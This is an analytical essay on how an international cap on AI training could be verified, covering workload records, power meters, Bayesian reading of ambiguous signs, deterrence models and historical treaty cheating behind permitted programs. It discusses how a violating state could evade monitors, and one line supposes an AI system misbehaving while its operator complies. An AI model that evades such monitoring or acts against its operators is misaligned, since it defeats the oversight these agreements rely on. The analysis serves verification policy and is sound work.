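It also weakens the checks that restrict a server to inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that such checks might hardly slow reinforcement learning. Its author initially thought existing prototypes would probably be ineffective, but added after more discussion that stricter versions were probably feasible at short notice. So the problem may be solvable, but demonstrating that a check works against pretraining isn't enough to show that it is.

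As Daley noted, models can also gain abilities from extra computation during inference. Many now generate long chains of reasoning before they answer, so state B could run a permitted model on more chips and get better results without breaking a training cap. Scher and Thiergart focused on pretraining but acknowledged that future agreements might have to cover inference and later stages of training.

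### Workload records

If a monitor can't identify the work from outside, it can ask the operator for a record of what its chips did. The monitor then checks that the recorded jobs account for nearly all the available computing time. To test the records, it reruns randomly chosen parts of the work on computers that both sides trust.

Power meters provide a second check. If a data center reports a month of customer inference, but its chips used far more electricity than those jobs needed or the jobs took oddly long, some work may be missing from the records. There may also be an innocent explanation, such as inefficient software or a job that crashed and restarted. Other claims are suspicious because they are implausible in themselves. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that says it spent $1 billion worth of computing on weather simulations.

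Records that account for 95 percent of a data center's computing in a year would leave far too little unexplained for a violation. At the speeds assumed for state B, reaching the cap takes about 69 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour). Each data center has about 88 million chip-hours available in a year, so only about 4 million would be unexplained.

Across all 200 data centers, however, the unexplained 5 percent comes to about 876 million chip-hours, enough for twelve prohibited runs if B could combine them. The records would have to account for about 99.6 percent of B's computing before the remainder was too small for one prohibited run. Baker and colleagues conclude that measurements from outside the chip suit agreements that can tolerate a relatively small undeclared share. Even a small share can be a lot of computing in a country with a large AI industry.

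Chips that logged their own work could leave a much smaller margin of error. But the monitor would have to trust chips that the other state controls and may have built. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant security technologies from Intel and its competitor AMD. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

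### Researchers and what they publish

Researchers, like chips, are dual-use. Someone who knows how to train a permitted model efficiently can use the same knowledge to train a prohibited one. A data center that hires many experts in large training runs might be starting a secret project or a new product. It would be more suspicious if several well-known researchers left commercial jobs and appeared nowhere else, but a permitted military project could explain that too.

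Publications give a rough idea of how many people a frontier model involves. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in three papers: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who could notice a violation, such as the people who build and maintain data centers. But the GPT-4 paper did not disclose the amount of computing used in training, for competitive and safety reasons. If commercial developers already keep such details secret, a lack of publications is weak evidence of cheating.

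People can explain what a job was for, which meters can't measure. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees confidentially read some of their employer's declarations to spot false ones. Employees would also meet monitors regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence them. Rewards and anonymous reporting could encourage them to speak. In interviews, a monitor could ask several employees the same narrow questions and look for contradictions.

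Governments already use all these methods in other fields. A violator can weaken them by limiting a project to a few loyal people and watching them closely. A disgruntled employee might also make a false accusation, so monitors would still want technical evidence alongside testimony. Automation may also reduce the number of people involved. Baker and colleagues expect managers and data center workers to remain even if AI systems do all the engineering, but those workers may not know what a model is for.

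### Plan A and its critics

The most detailed attempt to combine these methods is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chip factories, their customers and data centers would all have to register and accept inspections. Any data center that trains AI would publish basic facts about its training runs and be able to prove what code it was running.

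In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote Plan A, said that about 99 percent of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centers that states could declare. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports a separate target of tracking 98.5 percent of chips under the deal, and says the verification technology would take one to two years to develop. Kokotajlo estimated that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions, with an extra 0.1 to 1 percent on the price of each new data center.

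Whether tracking 98.5 percent of chips is enough depends on the agreement. State B has 2 million chips in its declared data centers. If it also had 30,000 secret chips, or 1.5 percent of that number, it could use them to exceed its cap in about 97 days. Plan A doesn't rely on such a fixed cap. It lets permitted AI keep improving, and Kokotajlo argues that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects. If he is right, a small violation is tolerable because it gives the violator no lead.

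Ordinary computers are another possible gap in monitoring. Astral Codex Ten cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, which no government could assemble secretly. According to Plan A, this could change if production of consumer devices grew very quickly.

Some critics doubt that counting chips is the right approach. One commenter on the launch post argued that researchers would probably discover a much more efficient way to train AI, after which modest hardware would be enough. The commenter wanted to restrict what researchers publish, whereas Plan A would require companies to publish their methods. People who replied pointed out that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and one estimated that about 90 percent of that progress depends on large amounts of computing. A member of the Plan A team was open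 to stricter rules if politicians would support them, but worried that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks.

The 90 percent figure is one person's estimate, but the objection is serious for any agreement based on training compute, because each improvement in algorithms makes the untracked chips more useful. Baker and colleagues also think preventing violations of a fixed size forever probably isn't viable, and they see verification as a way to gain time to prepare defenses.

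*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes a different complaint, that Plan A explains at length how governments would make computing visible but contains no procedures for making decisions. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he imagines hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact, as American and Soviet officials were during the Second World War. This contact would help the two governments discuss a suspicious power reading, but it doesn't settle who decides whether the reading shows a violation.

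## Plausible deniability and the weight of ambiguous evidence

Plausible deniability is a violator's ability to offer an innocent explanation that the available evidence does not rule out. Suppose state A's meters show that one of state B's data centers ran at full load for five weeks, and B replies that a pharmaceutical customer was racing to meet a deadline. The reply may be true, but if B is cheating, it has plausible deniability unless A has evidence that contradicts the explanation.

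Secrecy differs from deniability because it leaves the violator with nothing to explain. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, cite the computer worm Stuxnet, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic sabotage. The attackers didn't need to deny anything because nobody had accused them. Evidence is ambiguous when it fits both a violation and lawful activity, whether or not anyone has cheated. Deniability also requires a violator who uses the lawful explanation as an excuse.

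Misattribution means blaming the wrong party for a real offense. In 1998, three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel broke into US military computers. The Defense Department attributed the intrusions to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, which the traffic had passed through.

### How far a sign should move belief

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. Write V for a violation, C for compliance and E for the evidence:

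P(V | E) = P(E | V) × P(V) / [P(E | V) × P(V) + P(E | C) × P(C)]

P(V) is the prior, the probability A assigned to a violation before seeing the evidence. P(E | V) is the chance of seeing such evidence if B is cheating, and P(E | C) is the chance of seeing it if B is complying.

Suppose the prior probability of a violation is 10 percent, and the evidence is several weeks at full load, which occurs in 80 percent of violations and 20 percent of compliant cases. Out of 1,000 cases, 100 are violations, and 80 of those show the sign. The other 900 are compliant, and 180 of those show it. When A sees the sign, it should therefore estimate the chance of a violation at 80 in 260, or about 31 percent. Now suppose commercial customers start running long jobs, and the sign appears in 60 percent of compliant cases. Then 540 compliant cases show it, and the chance of a violation falls to 80 in 620, or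 about 13 percent, even though violators show the sign as often as before. B can wait for the market to cause this change, or pay to bring it about.

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is P(E | V) divided by P(E | C). It is 4 in the first case and 1.33 in the second, and evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless. When signs are independent, their ratios multiply. If A starts at 10 percent, two independent signs with a ratio of 4 would raise its estimate above 50 percent, while it would need eight with a ratio of 1.33. But signs from one data center are rarely independent. A single busy customer would explain high power use, heavy network traffic and extra night staff.

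A state with many sites may be able to plausibly deny a violation even when a very good alarm flags one of them. The alarm rule in the example of state B flagged 90 percent of violations and 1 percent of compliant sites, so an alarm is 90 times as likely at a violating site as at a compliant one. If A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is cheating at exactly one of its 200 data centers, the chance for any particular center is 0.05 percent. An alarm there raises it to only about 4 percent, so B's innocent explanation for that center will usually be true.

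### Persuading everyone else

A may have stronger evidence that it can't show. Suppose an informant reports a prohibited run, and A considers such a report 50 times more likely if B is cheating than if it isn't. The report, combined with the weaker of the two signs above, raises A's belief that B is cheating from 13 percent to 88 percent. Publishing the report could expose the informant, so A shows its allies only the power readings, and they stay at 13 percent. An ally that started at 2 percent would end up below 3 percent.

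An accusing state needs to convince its allies if it plans a joint response, such as sanctions or a halt to chip exports. Courts may require more proof than governments do, and the mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons gave the public a reason to be skeptical. So a denial can be useful to a violator even when its main accuser doesn't believe it. Russia initially denied involvement when soldiers without insignia entered Ukraine in March 2014. Ukraine's government had little doubt that they were Russian, but the denial gave governments that didn't want to react a reason to wait.

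Intent is often harder to prove than the act. Under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, inspectors report what they found, and political authorities then decide whether a failure to comply resulted from honest error, negligence or intent (NDU Press, 2018). A violator that can't deny the event can still call it a mistake. Some disputes stay open, as with the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, which remained a mystery until Soviet politics thawed (Chayes, 2021, *Arms Control and Verification*).

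### Cheating, hardware fault or software error

The same problem takes a technical form in the design described in Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*. A already holds digital fingerprints of the network traffic, and random checks compare them with reruns of B's work. A mismatch could come from cheating, but also from a cosmic ray flipping a bit or evaluation software misjudging an unusual case. The checks deter less if B can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, but if A treats every bug as a violation, false accusations will soon wreck the agreement.

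Cankaya deals with part of this by rule. If B can't produce the data behind a fingerprint, or the data doesn't match it, B fails the check outright. But if a rerun gives a different output, or the two sides' checking computers disagree, someone has to investigate. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical and what causes them. They would also agree on a procedure in which B discloses more at each step until the parties can attribute the problem to error or malice. In the draft, Cankaya leaves open what an investigation would involve and asks readers what to borrow from nuclear, chemical and biological verification.

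The readers' main objection concerned false alarms. Cankaya argues for random checks on the grounds that a violator who must stay hidden has to avoid being caught even once. If 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,000 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This works only if a mismatch means cheating. If innocent faults also spoil 0.1 percent of records, a compliant operator would average three mismatches in 3,000 checks and a cheating operator about six. About one in twelve audits of compliant operators would show six or more by chance.

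One reader concluded that a cheater could "sit inside the noise band" and rely on repeated false alarms to make the monitor ignore anomalies. The reader argued that this problem could not be deferred as a political matter, because the detector produces the false alarms and their rate limits what any investigation can establish. The objection is strongest against the AI "inspector agents" that would judge whether a particular use was allowed. Checking a model against an approved list requires much less judgment.

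There may be fewer innocent explanations for a mismatch than the critics assume. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* describes tests of inference in dozens of setups, and in nearly all of them, reruns with the same settings matched to the last bit. If honest reruns almost never differ, P(E | C) is tiny and a mismatch is strong evidence. A critic of Cankaya's draft accepted this for inference but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it and exact repeatability isn't the default. The argument therefore has a serious gap when applied to a cap on training.

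Another commenter proposed a cheaper first step: using software to classify computing jobs from data that cloud companies already collect. A label of "potentially training" would be enough to trigger an inspection, without proof of a violation. This seems sensible, since a 13 percent chance of a violation may justify an inspection even though it is a poor basis for an accusation.

### Three inspections or seven

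In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect the sites of some unexplained tremors. They first asked for 12 to 20 inspections a year, then for 8 to 10, and by early 1963 for seven, while Khrushchev offered two or three.

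Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, attributed part of the gap to a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four inspections, while Dean insisted the figure was eight to ten. The informal talks had no interpreter, according to the US State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Kennedy also made two points about evidence in his letter that apply to computing. The first is that a tremor in a region with few earthquakes would be "highly suspicious", so P(E | C) would be low. The second is that the three automatic stations Khrushchev proposed, which lay outside the main earthquake zones, would help to detect tremors but probably not to identify them as earthquakes. A sensor that detects more events without explaining them leaves a monitor with more unexplained events to worry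 about.

More technical detail did not produce agreement on inspections. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that the two sides met ten times in January 1963 and exchanged lists of seismic stations and data on background noise before the Soviets ended the talks. In April the United States and Britain reportedly suggested a total of 30 inspections over seven years, according to Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*. In July Khrushchev refused to allow any. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

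Daley argues that the figures of three and seven inspections were political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The record mostly supports this, though science did affect the argument. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* reported that the United States wanted seven inspections to guard against hidden tests below five kilotons, but that better seismology had made its insistence on inspections look unwarranted. A compromise of five probably would not have worked either, since Khrushchev told Kennedy that inspections were unnecessary and had often called more than three a year tantamount to spying.

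The general thesis comes from *The politics of verification* (Gallagher, 1999), a history of the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. As Daley summarizes it, instruments and the difficulty of evasion limit the range of reasonable positions, but political actors decide how much of the remaining risk is tolerable, and "adequate" verification is whatever they settle on. For instance, a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, and physics alone did not settle the dispute over this risk. Opponents of a ban assumed that muffling was easy and treated any chance of it as disqualifying, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the blast and hide the other traces.

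An earlier article with the same main title, *The politics of verification* (1993), is blunter. It accuses opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in US monitoring and then presenting them as a fatal flaw. It argues that the main obstacle was the unwillingness of several administrations to accept further limits.

A compute cap would lead to the same contest, because negotiators can't determine by measurement how large a secret run they must be able to catch, or with what probability. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements". To help tell them apart, Daley suggests testing proposed evasions against assumptions both sides have agreed on in advance, with a jointly trusted panel for the sensitive cases. This would make doubts harder to invent, although the panel still couldn't decide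 how much risk a government should accept.

### Deterrence with imperfect evidence

A threat of punishment can deter even when the evidence is imperfect. Baliga and colleagues modeled how well such threats work, with cyberattacks in mind. In their model, several potential attackers face one defender, and at most one of them gets an opportunity to attack. The defender then sees a signal and decides whom to punish. The signal may be a false alarm, miss a real attack or point to the wrong attacker.

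An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender punishes it. The defender gains y from punishing a guilty party but loses 1 − y from punishing an innocent one, so it punishes a suspect when its belief in that suspect's guilt exceeds 1 − y. The attacker compares x with the extra risk of punishment from attacking, because a false alarm might get it punished even if it doesn't attack. Dual use reduces that extra risk. In the Bayes example, even if A punished B every time the sign appeared, cheating would raise B's risk from 20 to 80 percent in the first case but only from 60 to 80 percent in the second.

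The model's central result depends on there being more than one potential attacker. If North Korea attacks more often, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects Russia less, so Russia can attack at lower risk. American officials said that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. In a treaty between two states, A and B, suspicion can't shift this way, because A knows who runs B's data centers and is unsure only whether B broke the cap.

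What carries over is a version with a single attacker, which Baliga and colleagues also work out. Cheating is worth 1/3 to B. Punishing a guilty B is worth 1/2 to A, so A punishes only if it thinks guilt at least as likely as not. An ambiguous sign appears in 3/4 of violations and 1/4 of compliant cases. If B never cheated, A would ignore the sign, and B could then cheat safely. If B cheated often, A would punish every sign, and B would do better to comply. In equilibrium B cheats with a probability p that leaves A exactly undecided when it sees the sign:

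3p / (1 + 2p) = 1/2, so p = 1/4.

If A gets a better sensor that yields unmistakable proof in a quarter of all violations, the ambiguous sign appears alone in only half of violations, and its likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 2. A then hesitates when it has only the ambiguous sign, because a real violation might have left proof. The condition becomes 2p / (1 + p) = 1/2, so the better sensor raises the probability of cheating, p, to 1/3.

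The first two rows below are that example, and the last two apply the same reasoning to other rates of innocent signs.

| Evidence available to A | Ambiguous sign if B cheats | Ambiguous sign if B complies | Chance that B cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous sign only | 3/4 | 1/4 | 25% |
| Proof in 1/4 of violations | 1/2 | 1/4 | 33% |
| Fewer innocent signs | 3/4 | 1/8 | 14% |
| More innocent signs | 3/4 | 1/2 | 100% |

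In the last row, cheating raises B's risk of punishment by at most 25 percentage points. That is less than the 1/3 B gains by cheating, so B always cheats. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence in this model, so it is a safer aim than perfect proof.

The perverse result in the second row arises only if B knows about the sensor and A chooses its response after seeing the evidence. If A could commit in advance to its old policy, the sensor would do no harm. This supports Cankaya's call for agreeing on a procedure before the system goes into use. However, Baliga and colleagues find that a defender may do better to commit to a milder response to the most ambiguous signals, rather than a harsher one.

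The model still fits a treaty only loosely. It covers a single decision, while A would watch B for years and could let evidence build up. It also includes no allies to persuade, and its defender gives up nothing by responding, whereas A might have to abandon an agreement it values.

The culprit can also be uncertain when there are only two parties. B might claim that a company broke the cap without its knowledge, or that a foreign customer broke it on rented chips. One reader of Cankaya's draft noted that it doesn't cover an operator that complies while its AI system misbehaves. In each case B could admit that the run took place but deny ordering it. An agreement could remove this excuse by making each state responsible for all computing on its territory, but that would hold some governments to account for violations they had nothing to do with.

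## How states have hidden prohibited programs behind permitted ones

State B's excuses have many precedents. Since the First World War, several governments have used activities their treaties allowed as cover for building prohibited weapons or military equipment, and some maintained an innocent explanation for more than a decade.

### Maskirovka and the study of deception

The Soviet armed forces treated deception as a normal part of planning and called it maskirovka. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a 1923 publication by the Red Army's "Higher Schools of Military Maskirovka". According to Pirnie's *Soviet Deception Operations during World War II* (1985), the army's 1939 regulations already used the word for the same four methods as today.

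*A Little Masquerade* (Maier, 2016) describes four methods of deception. Concealment hides people, equipment and intentions. Imitation uses dummies, and becomes simulation if real soldiers and vehicles move among them. A demonstration or feint uses real forces to suggest a false plan. Disinformation spreads lies and half-truths, sometimes to the state's own citizens. Above all, the deception must be plausible, so a dummy trench belongs where a real one would make sense. Soviet researchers found that a fake site became much more believable if a tenth of its equipment and personnel were real. A dual-use program easily exceeds that share, since 199 of state B's 200 data centers serve customers.

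Soviet deceptions could last for months. *Maskirovka* (Beaumont, 1982) recounts how the Soviets used a captured German lieutenant colonel to convince Berlin that 2,500 German soldiers were fighting their way home behind Soviet lines. From August 1944 to April 1945, the Germans dropped supplies, agents and radio operators to this imaginary force. Each time they tried to verify that it existed, they came close to certainty but did not reach it.

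Western research on strategic deception grew slowly. In *Countering Strategic Deception*, Harris (1973) found no public sign that the US government had an organized way to detect foreign deception, but warned that the public record was murky. By 1980 the Naval Postgraduate School had a collection of studies by Reese, Heuer and colleagues (1980), and Beaumont wrote for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment in 1982. Scholars came to call the field "denial and deception". Denial means keeping an observer from collecting true information, and deception means feeding the observer false information. Roy Godson and James Wirtz, who edited a well-known 2002 book on the subject, treat them as separate activities that usually support each other. A violator depends more on deception at a declared site, because the observer already knows the building exists.

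The following four programs all had a permitted activity as their cover.

| Program | Cover | How long the cover lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German rearmament | Civil aviation, gliding clubs, tractors | About 15 years, until 1935 | Germany announced its new forces |
| Soviet biological weapons | Vaccines and medicines | About 16 years, until 1989 | A senior scientist defected |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Tracking satellites | Six years after its discovery, until 1989 | The Soviet government admitted the violation |
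| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Inspected civilian research | About ten years, until 1991 | Iraq lost a war |

### German rearmament

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and prohibited tanks, submarines and an air force. The victors sent a control commission to check that Germany disarmed. New York Journal of Books' *Spying on the Reich* dates the first plans for rearmament to soon after the treaty, long before Hitler came to power. Gliding clubs and civil airlines trained future military pilots, while Krupp and Daimler-Benz built prototype tanks under the name "large tractors".

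Germany did some of the work abroad. General Hans von Seeckt, who commanded its army from 1920 to 1926, wanted to cooperate with Soviet Russia, which War on the Rocks' *Sowing the Wind* calls the only other European state equally hostile to the status quo. German pilots and tank crews trained at Soviet bases that the control commission had no right to enter.

Foreign governments knew a good deal about this. In December 1926 the Manchester Guardian exposed the cooperation with the Soviets, and the scandal helped bring down the German government. The Allies withdrew their inspectors the following month anyway. After announcing its air force in 1935, Germany began exaggerating its strength to intimidate its neighbors.

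Barton Whaley, an American historian of deception, divided the years between the wars into three phases with different German aims and methods. Gordon (2018), in *Long-Term Deception*, accepts this division as history but warns against it for intelligence analysts, who have to judge a program while it is under way. A British analyst assessing German air power in 1938 would have been unwise to look back only as far as Hitler's rise to power. The monitor of an AI agreement would likewise need to keep old explanations on file and check whether they still fit.

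### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 allows work on dangerous microbes for protective and peaceful purposes. The Soviet Union founded Biopreparat at about the time it joined the convention. This nominally civilian organization employed tens of thousands of people and made real vaccines and medicines while secretly developing weapons. Foreign intelligence agencies could see fermenters and secure laboratories, but vaccine makers need those too.

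An accident at a related military laboratory almost exposed the weapons work in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. Livestock in the region did catch anthrax, so the explanation was plausible, and some Western scientists accepted it. Soviet doctors were still presenting it to American audiences in 1988.

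Investigators disproved the story once they could check its details. Infected meat usually causes intestinal disease, but local pathologists had kept tissue samples showing that victims had inhaled the spores. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had earlier found the Soviet account plausible, then led a team that mapped the victims' movements. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

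Biopreparat's cover failed in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. His account convinced the British and American governments that the work was offensive. When British and American experts toured several sites in January 1991, their Soviet hosts still called it defensive. Yeltsin publicly admitted to the program in 1992.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

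The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the superpowers to build new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outward. A large radar further inland could help guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defense, which the treaty banned. But the treaty made an exception for radars that track satellites.

In 1983 US satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, facing northeast across Soviet territory. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviet government said the radar would track objects in space. The US government replied that it closely resembled known Soviet early-warning radars and was badly placed for watching satellites. The Soviets then accused the United States of breaking the treaty with its own radars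 in Greenland and Britain. Three members of Congress toured the unfinished site in 1987, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989.

The Soviet cover story for the radar didn't fool the US government, but it prolonged the dispute for six years. The eventual admission followed a change in Soviet policy rather than better photographs. The American case was unusually strong because the treaty restricted a radar's location and direction, which are visible in satellite images. In the same period, the Soviets used a different tactic for their missile tests, encrypting the data so that the US had less to interpret.

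### Iraq before 1991

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its declared nuclear material. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began secretly developing ways to enrich uranium. Inspectors kept visiting its declared facilities and found the material in place. The weapons program was operating in buildings next door, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

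The inspectors had done roughly what their agreement required, which was to check declared sites. Negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to find and report any secret sites, and had thought most states would find it too difficult to produce nuclear material without outside help.

Iraq's choice of enrichment method made its nuclear program harder to find. It enriched uranium with giant electromagnets, a technique that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned as inefficient, so few foreign analysts were looking for such a plant. Outsiders learned how far the program had got only after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War led to much more intrusive inspections. Iraq had far less to hide after 1991, but its evasiveness led observers to overestimate what remained.

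### Why expected stories are believed

In *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (1981), Heuer, who had worked for the CIA, gave the best-known explanation for such failures. He argued that reinforcing what a target already believes is far easier than changing its mind. When evidence is ambiguous, people rely more on their expectations to interpret it. Analysts usually start on a problem early, when the evidence is worst, and their first impression persists after better evidence arrives.

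New information tends to come in pieces too small to overturn the first impression. Once analysts have put a judgment in writing, their organization also has a stake in its being right. In state B's case, analysts would find a separate commercial explanation for each month's unusual power reading and never ask how likely the whole series is.

In an extreme wartime example from Heuer, British intelligence secretly controlled several German agents and tried to discredit one of them so that the Germans would trust the others more. The Germans refused to believe he had changed sides, no matter how blatantly he misbehaved.

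Heuer's historical evidence comes from Whaley's collection of 68 cases of surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91 percent of the cases in which someone attempted it, and 79 percent of the cases exploited what the target already believed. Some warning leaked out every time. These figures probably overstate how well deception works, because historians are more likely to write about a dramatic success than about a trick that failed because nobody noticed it. Deceptions that were never discovered can't appear in the sample, which biases the figures the other way. Most battlefield deceptions also have to last only until an attack begins, while Biopreparat's had to last for years.

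### Seeing deception where there is none

A monitor can't solve the problem just by becoming more suspicious. Whaley found ten cases in which a detailed attack plan reached the enemy beforehand. The enemy misjudged nine of the plans, believing all five fakes and dismissing four of the five real ones as fakes.

Both sides on the Eastern Front wrongly dismissed evidence of a coming attack as deception. Pirnie describes how Stalin dismissed reports of German preparations in 1941 as a Western trick to draw him into the war. In June 1944, German intelligence saw Soviet forces gathering opposite Army Group Center and judged it an apparent deception. The offensive that followed destroyed about 25 German divisions. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence estimated that Egyptian President Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably cover for an attack. Sadat came, and the two countries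 later made peace.

Heuer suggests that deception is a tempting explanation because it makes confusing events look orderly, it fits a low opinion of the adversary, and almost any evidence can be made to support it. An analyst who suspects deception also tends to wrongly discard evidence that doesn't fit their original belief. For example, A will mistake B's genuine customer records for forgeries if it is sure that B is cheating, or a defector's true report for a forgery if it trusts B.

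### Testing the innocent explanation

Collecting more information may not help, since Heuer cites experiments in which it made people more confident but no more accurate. The political scientist Abraham Ben-Zvi studied five surprise attacks and found that in each case general assumptions had prevailed over specific warnings. He proposed that analysts give such warnings more weight. Heuer partly agreed, but objected that Ben-Zvi had left out the cases in which analysts rightly ignored an alarming sign, so following his proposal would also produce more false alarms.

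Heuer preferred to have analysts list every plausible explanation, including deception, and work out what evidence each should leave. They would then look for evidence that is much more likely under one explanation than another, which is a practical use of the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule. They would also check whether any expected evidence is missing. If a pharmaceutical customer really used B's data center for five weeks, there should be a contract, payments, incoming data and scientists who received the results. For problems too big for one person, Heuer suggested a permanent staff to make the case for deception, so that nobody has to argue both sides.

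Heuer offered these as suggestions and did not show that they catch more deceptions. Much of the underlying evidence comes from laboratory experiments, and it is hard to prove that a particular bias caused a particular intelligence failure. But checking a cover story's details worked at Sverdlovsk and helped in Syria. After Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. This is one reason to require detailed declarations even from a state that may lie, because a more detailed story contains more claims that can be checked and found false.

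### The record of nuclear verification

Monitoring failed to some degree in all four cases, so they give a one-sided picture. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reviewed the record of three kinds of agreement: nonproliferation treaties, limits on US and Soviet or Russian weapons, and test bans. In each group, the strongest monitoring system in wide use has had no known major failure.

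The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA developed in response to Iraq's secret nuclear program, is the strongest system for nonproliferation. It lets inspectors investigate and take samples at almost any location. In Iran, samples from three suspect sites contained processed uranium particles that the government struggled to explain.

Older safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Yet according to the same review, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under those safeguards. Iraq came close after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, when it began preparing to use inspected reactor fuel for a bomb. The record suggests that inspections at declared sites led states to cheat elsewhere.

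The success of the stronger system, the IAEA's Additional Protocol, is less certain because it has had few serious tests. No state is known to have tried to build a secret plant for making nuclear material while under the protocol, which dates only from the late 1990s. This could mean that the protocol deters cheating, that few states wanted to cheat, or that a state cheated without being caught. The IAEA often can't rule out a violation. For 2021, it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with a protocol in force had undeclared nuclear activities.

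It seems unlikely that many nuclear weapons programs remain undiscovered. States that want a bomb for deterrence or prestige have a reason to reveal it, and new leaders sometimes expose what their predecessors did. A secret AI model would be less likely to come to light in this way, because its owner could use it for research, espionage or business without disclosing it.

### A race between hiding and finding

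How well a state could hide a program also depended on the technology of the time. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help a state hide a nuclear program and technologies that help others find it. Commercial demand continuously improves the technologies for hiding, especially AI and 3D printing. Governments tend to improve detection technologies in jumps after a crisis, as when Iraq's hidden nuclear program led to the Additional Protocol.

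The model gives hiding a score of 20 at the start and detection a score of 50. The chance that monitors catch a secret program depends on the gap, which is the hiding score minus the detection score:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The chance of detecting a program is 98 percent when detection scores ten points higher than hiding, 55 percent when the scores are equal, and 12 percent when hiding scores ten points higher. It never falls below 10 percent, because luck or an informant may always expose a program.

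Allison and Herzog assume that states around the world start an average of 0.05 secret programs a year. In a second version, the rate can rise to 0.2 when hiding is far ahead of detection. The table gives the chance that at least one program goes undetected over ten years. "Large upgrades" means three big improvements in detection, starting in the first year, instead of two modest ones.

| Initial doubling time of hiding technology | Fixed rate, modest upgrades | Fixed rate, large upgrades | Rising rate, modest upgrades | Rising rate, large upgrades |
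|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Better detection almost eliminates the risk when hiding improves slowly, but it makes little difference when hiding improves at the fastest pace, unless the rate of attempts can rise. When hiding improves quickly, making an upgrade two years earlier helps more than doubling its size.

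The percentages deserve little confidence because nobody can measure the two scores. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. They support their rate of 0.05 by counting programs discovered after 1991, which leaves out any that stayed hidden. The warning about timing is more robust, and it applies to a training cap because companies keep developing more efficient algorithms for ordinary commercial reasons. If a monitor waits for a scandal before buying better sensors, the sensors may arrive too late.

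### What carries over to AI computing

State B would have some of the advantages these governments had. Its computing industry is real, as the Soviet vaccine industry was. Inspectors with access only to declared machines could repeat the mistake made in Iraq by checking one hall of a data center while a prohibited run went on in the next.

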